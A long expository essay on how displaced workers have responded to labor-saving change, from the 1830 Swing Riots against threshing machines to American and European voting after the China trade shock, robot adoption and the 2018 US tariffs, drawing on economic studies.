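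In 1850 six men with a two-horse machine could thresh 160 bushels in a ten-hour day. One man with a flail would have needed about 29 days to thresh the same amount, so each day the machine ran eliminated roughly 23 days of paid work. It created little new work for the men it displaced, because farmers ran it with horses, women and boys.

### From Wimbledon to Kent

Laborers objected to threshing machines almost as soon as the machines reached southern England. Griffin describes a farmer named Patterson who installed one at Wimbledon, near London, in 1791 and offered to thresh his neighbors' crops. Local laborers threatened to burn the machine. Crowds in Suffolk and Essex broke machines in 1816, and over four days in March 1822 laborers near Diss, on the Norfolk–Suffolk border, destroyed or dismantled at least twenty. Griffin notes that the machines had become much more common between those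 two outbreaks, so the attacks of 1816 had not kept them out of the region.

The riots of 1830 followed a wet summer, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. They began in August around Elham in East Kent. The National Archives' *What caused the 'Swing Riots' in the 1830s?* reproduces a letter in which the clerk to the East Kent magistrates reported midnight attacks by a gang of more than 200. Hardly anyone would give the magistrates evidence, because the gang had intimidated the witnesses.

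The unrest spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents, among them arson, looting and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830, crowds attacked 514 threshing machines. Some crowds demanded payment for breaking machines. According to the Hungerford Virtual Museum's *Berkshire to Botany Bay*, one had a rule of demanding £2 for each machine it broke, and a farmer near Kintbury paid. Machine-breaking could therefore bring in money immediately as well as protect winter work, which blurs Hobsbawm's distinction between bargaining by riot and hostility to the machine itself.

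Army units put down the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

Bad harvests and low wages could have caused riots without any machines. Voth told the American Economic Association that this kind of unrest is like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match and researchers need to explain why the forest was dry. Caprettini and Voth used data on 9,674 parishes, the small districts that administered poor relief, to measure how much the machines had contributed.

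To locate threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one. Some advertisements offered a farm for sale or lease with its machine, and others came from manufacturers listing their customers. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines described in the Board of Agriculture's county surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

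That gap could make the link between machines and riots look stronger or weaker than it was. A parish might have had both for another reason, such as large farms with many hired men. Farmers who feared a riot might also have gone without a machine, which would hide part of the link.

Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to address this problem. Early machines threshed wheat profitably but not other grains, and farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because Britain's wet clays were hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type was unrelated to poor relief spending, population density, occupations or the number of riots before 1830. If parishes with light soil had more riots in 1830, the most likely reason is that they had more machines.

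The estimate comes from dividing one difference by another. With the authors' full set of controls, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil, and 0.033 fewer recorded machines:

$$\frac{-0.214}{-0.033} \approx 6.5 \text{ riots per recorded machine.}$$

The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is too high to take literally. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the records would have caused about 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The estimate is probably too high because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them (11%). If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the real difference in the number of machines was nine times the recorded difference, and each machine accounted for about 0.7 riots. That is still a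 large effect compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

Even with better records, the soil method could mislead, because wheat farming may have made a parish more prone to riot in some other way, for instance by leaving more men dependent on a single winter job. The authors control for how well each parish suited cereals in general, and they find no link between soil and earlier riots. But they found only 679 incidents of arson or machine-breaking from 1758 to 1829, so they could have missed a modest link.

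Machines led to less unrest where laborers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearer to one of 15 manufacturing centers, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Workers near a growing town could leave, so they had less reason to stay and fight. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both comparisons suggestive because they use simple correlations rather than the soil method. The enclosure result also fits poorly with the location of the riots, since the heavily enclosed Midlands had almost none.

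Their article shows that machines displaced workers and that displaced workers rioted, which is the first half of the balancing feedback. It does not measure whether the riots then reduced the number of machines.

### What farmers did with their machines

Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that after the riots many farmers voluntarily stopped using their machines to placate the laborers, and that others did so on their landlords' instructions. A farmer who stopped using a machine he had already paid for lost its savings without getting his money back, so he must have had a strong reason, and the timing leaves little doubt that it was the riots.

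The pause did not last everywhere. In Collins's four-period history of the machine, adoption sped up after the second period ended in 1835. By the 1880s machines threshed nearly all of Britain's grain. If the typical farmer who gave up his machine in the winter of 1830–31 went back to one in the second half of the 1830s, the riots gave laborers about five to ten more winters of hand threshing.

Some of the effect lasted longer. Collins believes that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. Many farmers who brought machines back used them at first only for wheat and left barley and other grain to men with flails. In the 1840s several tried hand-powered machines, perhaps because these displaced fewer people. Both practices slowed displacement even on farms that had a threshing machine, and neither would show up in a simple count of machines.

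Unemployment data collected in 1834 suggest that the riots had not removed the machines' effect by then. Caprettini and Voth compared the data with their machine records and found that unemployment rose more between summer and winter in parishes where machines had spread before the riots than in parishes where they had not. If rioters had driven the machines out permanently, a return to hand threshing should have closed most of that gap. But the data cover only about 570 parishes, and those with machines may have had worse winters for other reasons.

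### The finding that disappeared

Caprettini and Voth made a stronger claim in an earlier discussion paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, than in their published article. They wrote in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots. If that is right, it is the best statistical evidence that machine-breaking slowed automation anywhere in England.

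The December 2019 draft of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* no longer mentions the slowdown in its abstract, and the text of the 2020 article gives no estimate of it. The journal prints only short papers, so Caprettini and Voth may have cut the result for space rather than because they doubted it.

There are still good reasons to doubt it. Rioters attacked machines in wheat-growing parishes, often far from industry, where wages were low and other jobs scarce. Those conditions would have held back later machine purchases and patents even if nobody had rioted. The soil method cannot fix this problem, because soil affected how useful a threshing machine was. If light-soil parishes bought more or fewer machines after 1830, either their riots or their wheat could be the cause.

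Parishes with riots were also more likely to have had machines already. Farmers who own a working machine do not need another, so new purchases there could have fallen even without the riots. But if news of the riots also frightened farmers in quiet parishes, the comparison would understate the riots' effect.

Newspaper advertisements would be a shaky basis for measuring later adoption, because they missed machines in nearly nine-tenths of the parishes where rioters found them. Farmers in riot districts also had a new reason not to advertise that they owned a machine, so in a comparison that relies on advertisements, fewer advertisements would look like fewer machines.

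The patent result has a different problem. In *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*, Macdonald counts 21 patents for threshing machines between 1789 and 1817, nearly all by southern builders, and none between 1818 and 1840. Patenting had therefore stopped twelve years before the riots began, so the riots did not cause the lack of patents, though they may still have discouraged other kinds of invention nearby.

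### Cheap labor and doubtful machines

Macdonald argues that southern farmers did not much want the machines to begin with. In Scotland and northern England, farms competed for workers with ports and coal mines, and machines did work that farmers could not find men to do. In 1791, a County Durham farmer wrote that those who used to thresh had full employment in the fields. A survey in the early 1850s put farm wages in the north 37% above those in the south. Greenwich Hospital, a large northern landowner, kept building threshing machines on its farms after 1815, including a steam-powered one that cost £550.

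In the south, labor was cheap except during the Napoleonic Wars, and wages fell when soldiers came home. A good machine cost £100 or more, at a time when over £15 would have seemed exorbitant for a plow or a cart. Southern builders tried to lower the price by making smaller machines, but many of these worked badly. Farmers also complained that machines broke the straw, which those near London could otherwise sell. Macdonald concludes that southern machines were barely profitable in wartime and an extravagance afterward, and that many farmers hardly seemed sorry to lose theirs in 1831.

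The riots' effect depends on whether southern farmers were still buying machines in 1830. Caprettini and Voth say adoption accelerated after 1810 as machines became cheaper and more reliable. Griffin, citing Neil Fox's article on central southern England in the *Agricultural History Review*, also says machines were spreading in the years before 1822. Macdonald, in the same journal, thinks farmers had even less reason to introduce them after the war than during it. If purchases were rising, the pause after 1830 reversed the trend. If they had already stalled, farmers may have put away machines they would soon have abandoned anyway.

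The number of machines in the south is almost as uncertain as the trend. Macdonald uses an older count of 390 machines broken in 21 counties and takes the small number as a sign that there were few to break. By contrast, a researcher has traced more than 500 wheelhouses, the sheds that covered the horses, in Northumberland alone. But if only one in nine parishes with machines appears in newspaper advertisements, the 466 that do imply a total of over 4,000 across England and Wales. The 514 machines that rioters attacked would then be at most an eighth of all machines. If Macdonald is right, rioters wrecked a large share of a small southern stock, and many farmers would have had to spend money on a doubtful investment to replace it. If the higher estimate is right, rioters wrecked a small share, and any large fall in use came from fear among farmers whose machines had survived.

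The riots mattered even though threshing machines brought farmers little profit, and the low profits help explain why threats worked so well. A Yorkshire mill owner who stood to lose his business without shearing frames would barricade his mill and hire guards. A Hampshire farmer who saved a few pounds a year with a horse-powered thresher had much less to fight for, and a single rick fire could cost him more than the machine had ever saved him. Cheap labor also strengthened the laborers' leverage, because it made the machine easier to give up.

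### Who paid for the men out of work

Poor relief further reduced the savings from threshing machines. Each parish supported its unemployed through a local property tax, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers might have to help pay for their relief. He shared that cost with the rest of the parish, however, while keeping the savings from the machine. The agricultural writer William Marshall observed in 1815 that where workers were plentiful, machines harmed the parish even though large farmers might profit from them.

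Small farmers therefore had two reasons to dislike their larger neighbors' machines. They paid part of the cost of relief, and they had to compete with farmers who could sell grain more cheaply. Griffin mentions a farmer named Goose who bribed laborers to break a machine at Ditchingham, Norfolk, in 1822. Other parishes worked out peaceful arrangements. According to Collins, some paid farmers a subsidy to thresh by flail. A Northamptonshire farmer explained that because his populous parish was short of work, he used his machine only when his men preferred to do something else.

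Some magistrates sympathized too. In November 1830, magistrates at North Walsham in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines and to raise wages. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, wrote to magistrates the next month to forbid such concessions. The central government was as hostile to machine-breaking as it had been in 1812, but it could not force farmers to use their machines.

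The influence of landlords, ratepayers and magistrates should be counted as part of the riots' effect, because most of them had tolerated the machines for years and acted only when crowds began breaking them. Their doubts about the machines still mattered, since the same riots would have achieved less against a machine that every property owner in the parish wanted.

### The return of the machine

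As threshing machines returned, southern farmers increasingly turned to portable ones, whose owners took them from farm to farm and charged by the quantity threshed. Meikle's design filled two floors of a barn, and each farm needed its own. Builders in Essex and Suffolk had rented out portable machines since at least 1809, and in 1841 the engineering firm Ransomes introduced one driven by steam. Sharing made the machines worthwhile for farms too small to buy their own.

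This complicates Hobsbawm's verdict. Even without the riots, the old fixed machines might never have returned to southern barns in large numbers, because farmers had found something better. The effect on laborers depended on when machines of any kind took over the threshing, and Macdonald thinks the flail was still important in the south in 1841, and possibly for some time after.

Portable machines also shifted the risk of an attack from the farmer to the machine's owner, because a farmer who hired one for two days had no expensive equipment in his barn all winter. Laborers still noticed when the machines arrived, and Griffin reports that hand threshers near Sheffield were hostile when a traveling machine appeared in 1829. But the machines that crowds attacked in 1830 had been easy to find because they stayed in one place.

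By the time the machines spread quickly, laborers also had less to fear from them. Collins links the growth in their use after 1835 to rising demand for farm labor, and the growth after 1850 to workers leaving for the towns. A machine introduced in 1855 often did work that nobody was left to do by hand. The delay therefore helped laborers more than its length suggests, because it moved some of the displacement from a time of high winter unemployment to one when displaced workers could find other jobs.

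No count of the jobs exists, but the Canterbury parish allows a rough estimate. If a machine did the parish's threshing with a fifth of the labor, twelve of the fifteen winter jobs would disappear. Twelve jobs in each of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked machines comes to about 3,800 jobs each winter. That is probably too high for those parishes, because the landowner described a place with an unusual amount of grain and not every farm in a parish had a machine. But the estimate also leaves out parishes where farmers put their machines away before a crowd arrived.

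The riots probably delayed machine threshing in much of the south by several years. The evidence is fairly strong for the winters just after 1830 and weak for any delay beyond the mid-1830s. The riots came about two decades after the machines began spreading faster, around 1810, and local attacks in 1816 and 1822 had not stopped the spread. Attacks had a strong effect on adoption only when they covered so many counties at once that farmers everywhere had to consider whether they would be next.

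### Wages, votes and the workhouse

Laborers also demanded higher wages. Many farmers agreed during the riots, but most of these raises disappeared soon afterward. Reversing a raise was easier than replacing a broken machine, because the farmer only had to pay less the following week, while a new machine cost money and could be destroyed too. The laborers also had no union to enforce an agreement.

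The riots had more lasting effects in Parliament. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the 1831 election, which the Whigs fought on a promise to reform the electoral system. They found that English constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometers elected more supporters of reform. Reformers won the election, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832.

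The act did not restrict threshing machines, and it left almost all farm laborers without a vote. In the counties, it gave the vote to tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. These were the larger farmers, and so the people most likely to own a machine. Aidt and Franck's finding is good evidence that riots can change a political system, but this change did not protect the rioters' work.

The Poor Law of 1834 affected laborers more directly. The government had appointed a commission on poor relief in 1832, while the riots were still recent, and the new law restricted relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people. Collins suggests that this may have created jobs, because employers often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to maintain him and his family in a workhouse. In five Norfolk unions (groups of parishes that ran workhouses under the new law), the number of able-bodied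 men on relief fell by 20% between 1835 and 1840, and spending fell by almost 25%. Dread of the workhouse could also have lowered these figures by keeping men without work away.

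## The China trade shock and how voters responded

Most of the American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s could vote, whereas almost none of the farm laborers who rioted in 1830 could. The job losses from Chinese imports are also better recorded than any earlier case of displacement, so economists know roughly how many jobs each part of the country lost, when, and how it voted afterward.

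A trade shock is a rapid rise in import competition that hits some industries and places much harder than others. Cheap imported chairs affect a furniture worker much as a chair-making machine does, because in both cases the factory needs fewer people. Buyers across the country each save a little, while a minority of people lose a great deal. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* estimates that 6.3% of Americans lost real income, even after accounting for cheaper goods.

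A backlash against imports should be more effective than one against machines, for two reasons. Voters can blame a foreign country for imports, whereas the people who profit from a machine are often their fellow citizens. Governments also already had tariffs, and customs officers to collect them, while the United States had no comparable system for slowing the spread of machines. Failure to slow imports in time would therefore be a reason to doubt that voters will slow automation, while success would be weaker evidence that they can.

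### How many jobs disappeared, and when

China's export boom began in the early 1990s, when its leader Deng Xiaoping extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment. It sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the shock then leveled off, with China keeping its large share of the American market but no longer increasing it much.

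Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) report in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* that American manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011. They estimate that trade with China caused a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs over that period, including jobs outside manufacturing. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) attribute the loss of 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to China, about a quarter of the manufacturing decline in those years. Their figure is lower partly because it covers fewer years and only manufacturing.

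The two million lost jobs were a small part of the American labor market, but they were concentrated in a few industries, such as textiles, furniture and home electronics, and in the towns that specialized in them. Autor and Hanson (2025), in *We Warned About the First China Shock*, cite Martinsville, Virginia, and High Point, North Carolina, which used to call themselves the sweatshirt and furniture capitals of the world.

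### How economists isolate the effect of imports

A national total cannot show how many of the lost jobs were due to imports, because robots, recessions and changing tastes also closed factories. The method that Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2012) used in *The China Syndrome* compares local labor markets instead. It divides the country into commuting zones, which are clusters of neighboring counties that share a workforce, and gives each zone a score for its exposure to Chinese imports:

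$$\text{exposure of zone } j \;=\; \sum_k \frac{L_{jk}}{L_j} \times \frac{\Delta M_k}{A_k}$$

Here $L_{jk}/L_j$ is the share of the zone's jobs in industry $k$ at the start. $\Delta M_k$ is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China, and $A_k$ is the initial size of the American market for them. The score is therefore an average of import growth across industries, weighted by each industry's share of the zone's jobs.

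Suppose that manufacturing provides 20% of the jobs in each of two zones. In the first zone, half of those manufacturing jobs are in furniture, where Chinese imports grow by 30% of the market, and the rest are in food processing, where imports do not grow. Furniture provides 10% of all jobs in this zone, so the zone's exposure is 10% of 30%, or 3 percentage points. In the second zone, all manufacturing jobs are in food processing, so its exposure is zero. Both zones depend equally on manufacturing, so if the first loses more jobs, a general decline in manufacturing is unlikely to be the reason.

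Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture. American furniture makers would then be hiring too, which would make the harm from imports look smaller than it was. The economists therefore isolate the part of import growth that matches growth in China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales rise in all of those countries at once, the cause is probably in China.

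The method could still go wrong if something else, such as a new labor-saving machine for making furniture, hit the same industries in every rich country at the same time. Autor and his coauthors have checked whether the industries and places hit by Chinese imports were on a different path before the shock, and mostly found that they were not. This makes a hidden cause less likely, although the check could not detect one that arrived along with the imports.

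### New jobs came, but mostly to other people

Later data made it possible to follow individual workers as well as places. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records of workers' jobs, earnings and locations from 2000 to 2019. The table restates its main results for a commuting zone with 100,000 working-age adults in 2000, comparing a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher with an otherwise similar zone. More than a third of manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large.

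| Difference due to greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

About one in seven manufacturing jobs, or 1,400, were lost, more than 40% of them after 2010, when the import surge had already ended. By 2013, other jobs had fully made up for the factory losses, but the share of adults with a job stayed low because the population grew faster than employment.

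The new jobs were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and most paid less than factory work. They went disproportionately to women, college graduates, immigrants, and young U.S.-born Hispanics who had been children when the shock began. Few of the factory workers moved into these jobs. The factory workers also became less likely to leave for another area, the opposite of what economists had expected. This drop was entirely among white men. Workers who had started in the top third of earners had roughly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019, but lower earners had not.

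Much of the decline in manufacturing employment involved no dismissals. Autor and colleagues calculate in their 2025 essay that a drop in young people entering manufacturing accounts for 56% of it. This kind of attrition gives people less obvious cause to protest, but it also left many older workers with stagnant earnings in changing towns, where they could still vote a decade later.

### Disputes over the size of the losses

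Comparing places shows whether Hickory, North Carolina, lost more jobs than a less exposed zone, but not how many jobs the whole country lost. If cheap Chinese parts helped factories everywhere, for instance, the comparison would miss that gain. To get a national total from local differences, a researcher has to assume something about what happened in places with no exposure. The 2021 estimate that Chinese competition accounted for 55% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population between 2000 and 2019 depends on such an assumption.

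The Cato Institute's *US Trade Policy toward China* cites a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues to argue that trade with China added American jobs overall, counting those at firms that bought cheaper Chinese inputs. But Autor and colleagues cite research that finds sizable job gains from imported inputs in Germany and not in the United States, Britain or France. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* also finds roughly no employment effect in American industries that bought from those competing with imports. A net gain in jobs therefore looks doubtful. A net gain in income is much more likely, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that there was one, though they describe it as small.

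A narrower criticism is that the original study combined the 1990s with 2000–2007. AEI's *You Autor Know* reports that when the economist Jonathan Rothwell analyzed the two periods separately, the effect was 63% smaller than the published one for the 1990s and 21% smaller for 2000–2007. A later study by Jakubik and Stolzenburg, using somewhat different data, found a larger effect than the original. A correction of a fifth would lower an estimate of 2 million jobs to 1.6 million, still within the range Autor and his coauthors give. It would not change the local pattern, which is what matters for elections.

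### What happened in American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the same exposure score to study politics. They matched commuting zones to congressional districts and compared a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

Between 2002 and 2010, the more exposed district became 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican to the House, relative to the less exposed one. Conservative Republicans made the gains, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats, and held them through 2016. Turnout rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the more exposed district. By 2016, contributions from its liberal donors had grown by about 55% more than in the less exposed district. Contributions from conservative donors had grown by about 26% more, though this estimate is less certain, and the growth in moderates' contributions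 hardly differed between the two districts.

The Republicans' share of the House vote did not rise overall. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost some in districts that were already safe for one party. This would explain how trade exposure changed who won without changing the average vote, but the estimates for each group of districts are imprecise.

The response also depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. Among exposed counties, those with a white majority moved toward conservative Republicans, while those where most voters were Hispanic or nonwhite moved toward liberal Democrats. This split makes it harder for displaced workers to form a single coalition.

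The effect on presidential elections was smaller. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote rose by about one point more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. In a related note, the same researchers calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than a point, so almost any other influence worth a point would also have been enough to change the result.

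### How far to trust the American results

The estimates are imprecise. For the 11.8-point effect on House seats, the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 23 points. The presidential estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive" and warn that splitting the sample by race raises the risk of false positives.

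Che and colleagues (2016), by contrast, found that Democrats gained votes in House elections in counties more exposed to Chinese competition, and that exposure seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that the House findings agree with their own, which show Republicans gaining seats but not votes. On the presidency, they point out that Che and colleagues studied 1992 to 2008 and combined races with and without an incumbent running. Both results could be right if exposed voters first turned to Democrats, who were then more skeptical of trade, and later to Trump.

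The timing raises a further doubt, because exposure to Chinese imports had no effect on which party won House seats before 2010, although most of the imports had arrived by then. The 2010 election followed a severe recession and brought members of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, into Congress. Trade may have weakened places where the recession then changed how people voted. In that case the trade shock helped cause the swing, but a similar shock in a calmer period might have produced a smaller swing.

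### Brexit and the nationalist vote in Europe

Job losses from Chinese competition were particularly large in the United States and Britain, where imports from China rose sharply but exports to China did not. In June 2016, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, measured each British region's exposure to three decades of growth in Chinese imports and found more support for leaving where exposure was greater. They argue that this was because imports displaced workers and the people who lost out were not effectively compensated.

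Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* compares Inner London, where 28% voted to leave, with Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, where 56% did. It attributes at least 18 points of that 28-point gap to the difference in import shocks. Inner London was among the areas of the country least inclined to leave, so this contrast is much more extreme than the American one between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Inner London's residents are also younger and better educated than those of the old industrial Midlands, and it is hard to be sure that a statistical model has weighted each of those differences correctly.

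*Not so far east* reproduced the Brexit result and then added imports from Central and Eastern Europe, which appeared to have a larger effect than imports from China. This supports the general claim that import competition influenced votes but weakens the idea that China was the main source.

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) extended the analysis to 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Districts with stronger import shocks gave more support to nationalist, isolationist and radical-right parties. Surveys of individual voters suggested that people reacted to the shock's effect on their region, not only to its effect on their own jobs. A shock can therefore sway many more voters than the number who lose their jobs, which strengthens the political response when displacement is concentrated in a few places.

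### Do voters react to robots in the same way?

In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American local labor markets by how many industrial robots their industries had adopted. After controlling for trade exposure and other explanations, they found more support for Trump in 2016 where robots had spread more. They estimated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. A smaller China shock would supposedly have tipped the same three states. In a race that close, several causes can each have been decisive, so the two estimates are compatible and do not show whether trade or robots mattered more.

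In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have held, based on characteristics such as age and education, and on the jobs that used to exist in the region. Looking only at current jobs would have missed many people whom robots had already displaced, since they would now be unemployed or doing something else. The researchers then combined the estimated occupations' vulnerability with the pace of robot adoption in the country. More vulnerable voters felt worse about their economic situation, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and supported the radical right more.

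So machines, like imports, appear to move votes to the right, but there is reason to expect a weaker reaction to machines. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade has such a large political effect because it harms an identifiable group in a limited number of places, whereas technology has affected rich cities with many office workers as well as factory towns. They do not test this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that a factory closure has a stronger local effect than a gradual loss of clerical jobs across many cities.

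### Whom the displaced blame

Workers displaced by automation may blame trade or immigration instead. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2022) used a 2016 national survey to compare American workers in occupations with different risks of automation. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor restrictions on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of such views. This is a correlation, and some of these workers may also have faced foreign competition. But if she is right, automation leads some workers to vote against trade and immigration rather than against automation itself.

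In Britain, similarly, Colantone and Stanig found no link between a region's support for leaving the European Union and the number of immigrants living or arriving there. But hostility to immigration did predict how individuals voted. The 2016 version of *Global Competition and Brexit* adds that this hostility followed the import shock more closely than it followed actual immigration. People in places that had lost factories to imports apparently became more opposed to immigrants whether or not many had arrived.

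An experiment in *Labor Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2019) gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. Participants read about a factory laying off workers for a randomly assigned reason: new technology, falling demand, bad management, or a move of production abroad. They then chose between no government action, financial help for the workers, and import restrictions. Moving production abroad led to the most support for import restrictions, especially when the jobs went to a poor country. But support for restrictions also rose when the reason was technology, even though import restrictions don't stop a factory from automating. This may be partly because participants had no option to restrict the technology.

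Telling people that automation is the real cause of job losses does not seem to change which policies they support. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang (2019) ran three survey experiments that informed American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang's later survey with Anil Menon on forecasts of AI had much the same result.

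These experiments measure the effect of reading a few paragraphs. People who lose a job to a program, or watch their neighbors lose theirs, may form firmer opinions. Politicians can also influence what voters blame. In 2016, candidates from both American parties named China as a main cause of the country's economic troubles and said much less about robots. A campaign that blamed automation as loudly might have changed more opinions than a survey's information sheet did.

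### Did the votes favor slowing the cause?

A 2015 study by Feigenbaum and Hall, which Autor and colleagues summarize, found that representatives from districts harder hit by Chinese imports gave more support to protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally strong in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as strong in competitive ones. Their voting on other subjects did not change systematically. Election results alone might suggest that representatives had not become more protectionist, because exposed districts elected more conservative Republicans, whose party had endorsed free trade since the 1950s.

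Feigenbaum and Hall also found that incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely to lose their seats, at least through the 2008 election. Representatives who feared losing seem to have changed their votes on trade before voters could remove them. Election results therefore understate the early political response, just as a count of riots understates the effect of a credible threat to riot.

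Even so, the response did not stop the import surge. China's share of world manufacturing exports tripled during the decade in which these representatives were voting for protection. The growth then slowed mainly because China's gains from moving workers into cities and private firms had begun to run out and its government had started to reverse some market reforms. Trump, who campaigned on restricting trade, won the presidency fifteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization. His tariffs on Chinese goods began in 2018, about eight years after the import surge had ended.

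The Brexit vote was a less direct response to Chinese competition. Leaving the European Union gave Britain control of its own tariffs but did not by itself restrict Chinese imports, and many leaders of the Leave campaign wanted freer trade with countries outside Europe. Leaving was a more direct response to imports from Central and Eastern Europe, which entered Britain freely under EU rules. If those imports mattered more, as *Not so far east* suggests, the Leave vote addressed the cause of voters' losses more directly than the China findings imply.

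The connection between the vote and its cause is weakest for robots. The politicians who benefited, Trump and the European radical right, campaigned mainly against immigration and, in Trump's case, trade. Restricting either would leave employers free to buy robots, and a shortage of immigrant workers could give some a reason to buy more.

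## Tariffs after the China shock and their effect on jobs

American voters eventually got much of the protection they had asked for. Between 2018 and 2019 the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, as Autor, Beck and colleagues report in *Help for the Heartland?* (2026). Joe Biden left those tariffs mostly unchanged, and Trump added much broader ones in 2025. The 2018–2019 tariffs came after most of the job displacement from Chinese imports. They won votes but brought back few jobs, if any.

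### Sixteen years from shock to tariff

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American manufacturing employment fell fastest in 2001–2003 and 2008–2009, when recessions added to the effect of imports, and the import surge leveled off around 2010. Trump won the presidency in November 2016. Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, date the first new tariffs, on washing machines and solar panels, to February 2018. Tariffs on steel and aluminum followed in March. The first tariffs on China alone, in July, covered $34 billion of goods, and another round in September covered nearly $200 billion more.

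About sixteen and a half years passed between China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the 2018 tariffs on China alone. Most of that delay was the almost fifteen years it took to elect a president who wanted to restrict imports. The tariffs followed 20 months after the 2016 election. Trump could move quickly because he used trade laws that Congress had passed in 1962 and 1974, which earlier presidents also had. The terms on which China joined also let the United States restrict sudden surges of Chinese goods until 2013, but presidents used the main provision only once, for tires in 2009.

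Most of the displacement was over before the 2018 tariffs. By 2019, a heavily exposed commuting zone of 100,000 working-age adults had lost 1,400 manufacturing jobs to imports. If the losses after 2010 came at a steady rate, about 95% of those jobs had gone by 2018. The tariffs could still protect the factories that had survived, but they could reverse the earlier losses only if companies built new ones. Keeping a furniture plant open in 2003 would probably have been easier than reopening it in 2018, after its suppliers had closed and its workers had retired. The effects of the 2018 tariffs are therefore weak evidence of what earlier protection would have done.

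### How the trade war affected local employment

Autor and colleagues measured how strongly the trade war affected each of 722 commuting zones. They first gave every industry $i$ a score for the protection it received:

$$\text{protection}_i = 100 \times h_i \sum_k m_{ik}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\tau'_{ik}}{1+\tau_{ik}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of its output that industry $i$ sells in the United States, and $m_{ik}$ is the share of American spending on the industry's goods that goes to imports from country $k$. The tariff on those imports is $\tau_{ik}$ before the trade war and $\tau'_{ik}$ afterward. As in the China shock studies, a zone's score is the average across its industries, weighted by jobs.

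Suppose that furniture makers sell 80% of their output at home, that Chinese furniture makes up 5% of American spending on furniture, and that the tariff on it rises from zero to 25%. The industry scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.223, or about 0.89. A zone with a tenth of its jobs in furniture and no other protected industry scores 0.089, compared with an average of 0.054 for 2018–2023.

The score for foreign retaliation similarly multiplies the share of an industry's output sold in each foreign country by the rise in that country's tariff. For farm subsidies, the researchers used actual payments per working-age adult under the Market Facilitation Program, which gave farmers more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020 to make up for lost exports.

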